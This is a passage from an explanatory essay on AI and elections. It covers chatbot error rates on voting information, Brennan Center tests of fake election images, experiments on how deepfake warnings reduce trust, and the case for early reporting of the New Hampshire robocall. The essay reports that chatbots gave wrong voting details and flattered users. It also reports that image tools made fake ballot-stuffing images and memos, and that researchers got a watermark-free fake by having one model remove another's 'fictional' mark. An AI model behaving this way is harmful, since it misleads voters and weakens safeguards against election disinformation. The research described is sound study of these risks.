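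An average also hides large differences between products, and most people ask only one chatbot. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Progress is hard to judge for the same reason. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) reports that in January 2024 testers rated 40 percent of the answers from five models as harmful. Chatbots have probably improved a good deal since then, but "harmful" and "could mislead a voter" are different standards, and different people applied them.

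All of these results show a hazard in the OECD's sense, not an incident. The people asking the questions were researchers checking the answers, so none of them lost a vote. For a wrong answer to do harm, a real voter has to ask the question, believe the answer, fail to check it and then miss the chance to vote. Some errors cannot do this, such as a deadline that is too early, which only makes people hurry. Claude's error about Michigan's 4th congressional district could have, because the registration deadlines it gave were later than the real ones. But Michigan allows in-person registration through election day, so a voter who trusted the chatbot could still have registered and voted.

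Election officials could find out how often the harm occurs by asking people who arrive on the wrong day, or without the right documents, where they got their information. Surveys of non-voters could include the same question.

AI tools have given false election information outside tests in a few cases. In *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information*, Clapman (2024) described how Grok wrongly told X users in late July 2024, after Biden had left the race, that Kamala Harris could not head the Democratic ticket. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt argues that a chatbot can give such a story more credibility than any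 social media post. She may well be right, since people use chatbots to check what they have seen elsewhere. The two cases show that the tools gave false answers, but not how many voters read or believed them.

### The Brennan Center's tests of fakes

The Brennan Center's researchers also posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, using real posts by election deniers and pressing further when the chatbots disagreed. All six chatbots disputed every theory. This surprised Norden, who had expected their habit of flattering users to lead them to agree. They did flatter users, often by praising their patriotism, but still presented the evidence. Their errors were mostly in the details. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

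The same companies' tools were much worse at refusing to make fake evidence. Ahmed reports that every tool tested produced convincing false content, including an image of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots declined to write 100 prompts for generating such images, but Grok wrote them. One version of ChatGPT would only make a fake Homeland Security memo if it was marked as fictional, so the researchers had a faster version remove the mark. Most chatbots also failed to recognise AI images, even ones they had made, so a voter who uses a chatbot to check a suspicious picture may be wrongly told it is real.

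The team repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement at only one of the companies. But the details Ahmed gives are milder than the title, since two tools had become more willing and one less. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused in April, though some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had improved, drawing cartoons instead of realistic scenes.

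These tests also show a hazard rather than actual harm, because researchers asked for the images and kept control of them. The tests are good evidence that company safeguards are weak. Weak safeguards matter most for people who would not know how to make a fake without help, since a forger who can already make one with another tool gains little from a chatbot.

### When the warning does the harm

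Officials often say that AI fakes erode trust, but they seldom measure the effect. The FCC wrote that Kramer's calls risked degrading the public's faith in elections, but it cited no survey. The general idea has some experimental support. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

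Warnings about fakes can have a similar effect. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran two online survey experiments before the 2020 American election, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). The warnings made participants no better at spotting manipulated videos but more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones. In a 2024 study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues found that common measures against misinformation, such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones.

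Warning voters about fakes is a bad trade-off when fakes are rare. Suppose 2 of every 100 political clips a voter sees are fake, and a warning makes the voter 10 percentage points more likely to reject any clip. For every 100 clips, the voter will on average reject 0.2 more fakes and 9.8 more genuine clips, or 49 genuine clips for every extra fake. This added distrust of genuine clips would help politicians who dismiss real evidence as AI-generated.

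Simon and Altay argue that alarmist talk about AI and elections could also reduce satisfaction with democracy. An American experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, published in 2024, supports them. General warnings about disinformation lowered people's satisfaction with democracy and raised their support for restricting speech online. All of these experiments measured survey answers, mostly right after a single message, so they cannot show the effect of years of alarming headlines.

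Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at a free speech organisation, thinks alarm about AI in elections has already produced bad laws. By September 2024, 19 American states had passed laws on AI in political campaigns. A federal judge blocked one of California's on free speech grounds, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Calvet-Bademunt would rely more on existing laws against fraud and defamation. The Kramer case helps his argument, since the $6 million fine came from the 2010 law on caller ID.

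Sources disagree about whether alarm over AI disinformation did any good in 2024. The Munich Security Conference attributed the negligible effect of AI disinformation that year partly to legislation and to restraint by companies and campaigns. Calvet-Bademunt replies that the EU's AI Act was not yet in force and many American states had no such laws. This answers the point about legislation well, but not the point about companies, which restricted their image tools and labelled some content because people were worried.

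### The case for reporting early

A newsroom that waited for proof of harm would publish too late to prevent any. The turnout records that might show whether the calls worked did not exist until after the vote. Sullivan heard from the first confused voter at 6:17 p.m. on Sunday, and the polls opened on Tuesday. On Monday morning, with news outlets already covering the calls, she reported them to the state attorney general, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake. Anyone who had believed the message on Sunday night had a full day to learn that it was false.

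The attention probably also made it harder to hide who was responsible. On Monday Kramer sent the magician a link to an article about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh". A month later the magician told NBC News what he had done, and Kramer admitted his part within three days.

Early reports do the most good when they correct a specific false belief instead of warning that voters can no longer believe their eyes. For example, a report that a recording is fake, and that voting in January does not prevent anyone from voting in November, corrects a belief that could keep someone from voting. Even specific fact-checks made people somewhat more sceptical of true claims in Hoes and colleagues' experiments, but they at least identified which claim to disbelieve.

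Sexual deepfakes need a different rule, because publicity spreads the harm that a report is meant to expose. Reporters should wait for the target's consent, even if that delays the story until after the election. The robocall story did not need to wait. Sullivan wanted the public to know as soon as possible, and a reporter needed only the recording, the White House's denial and the date of the vote to write a useful story on Monday.
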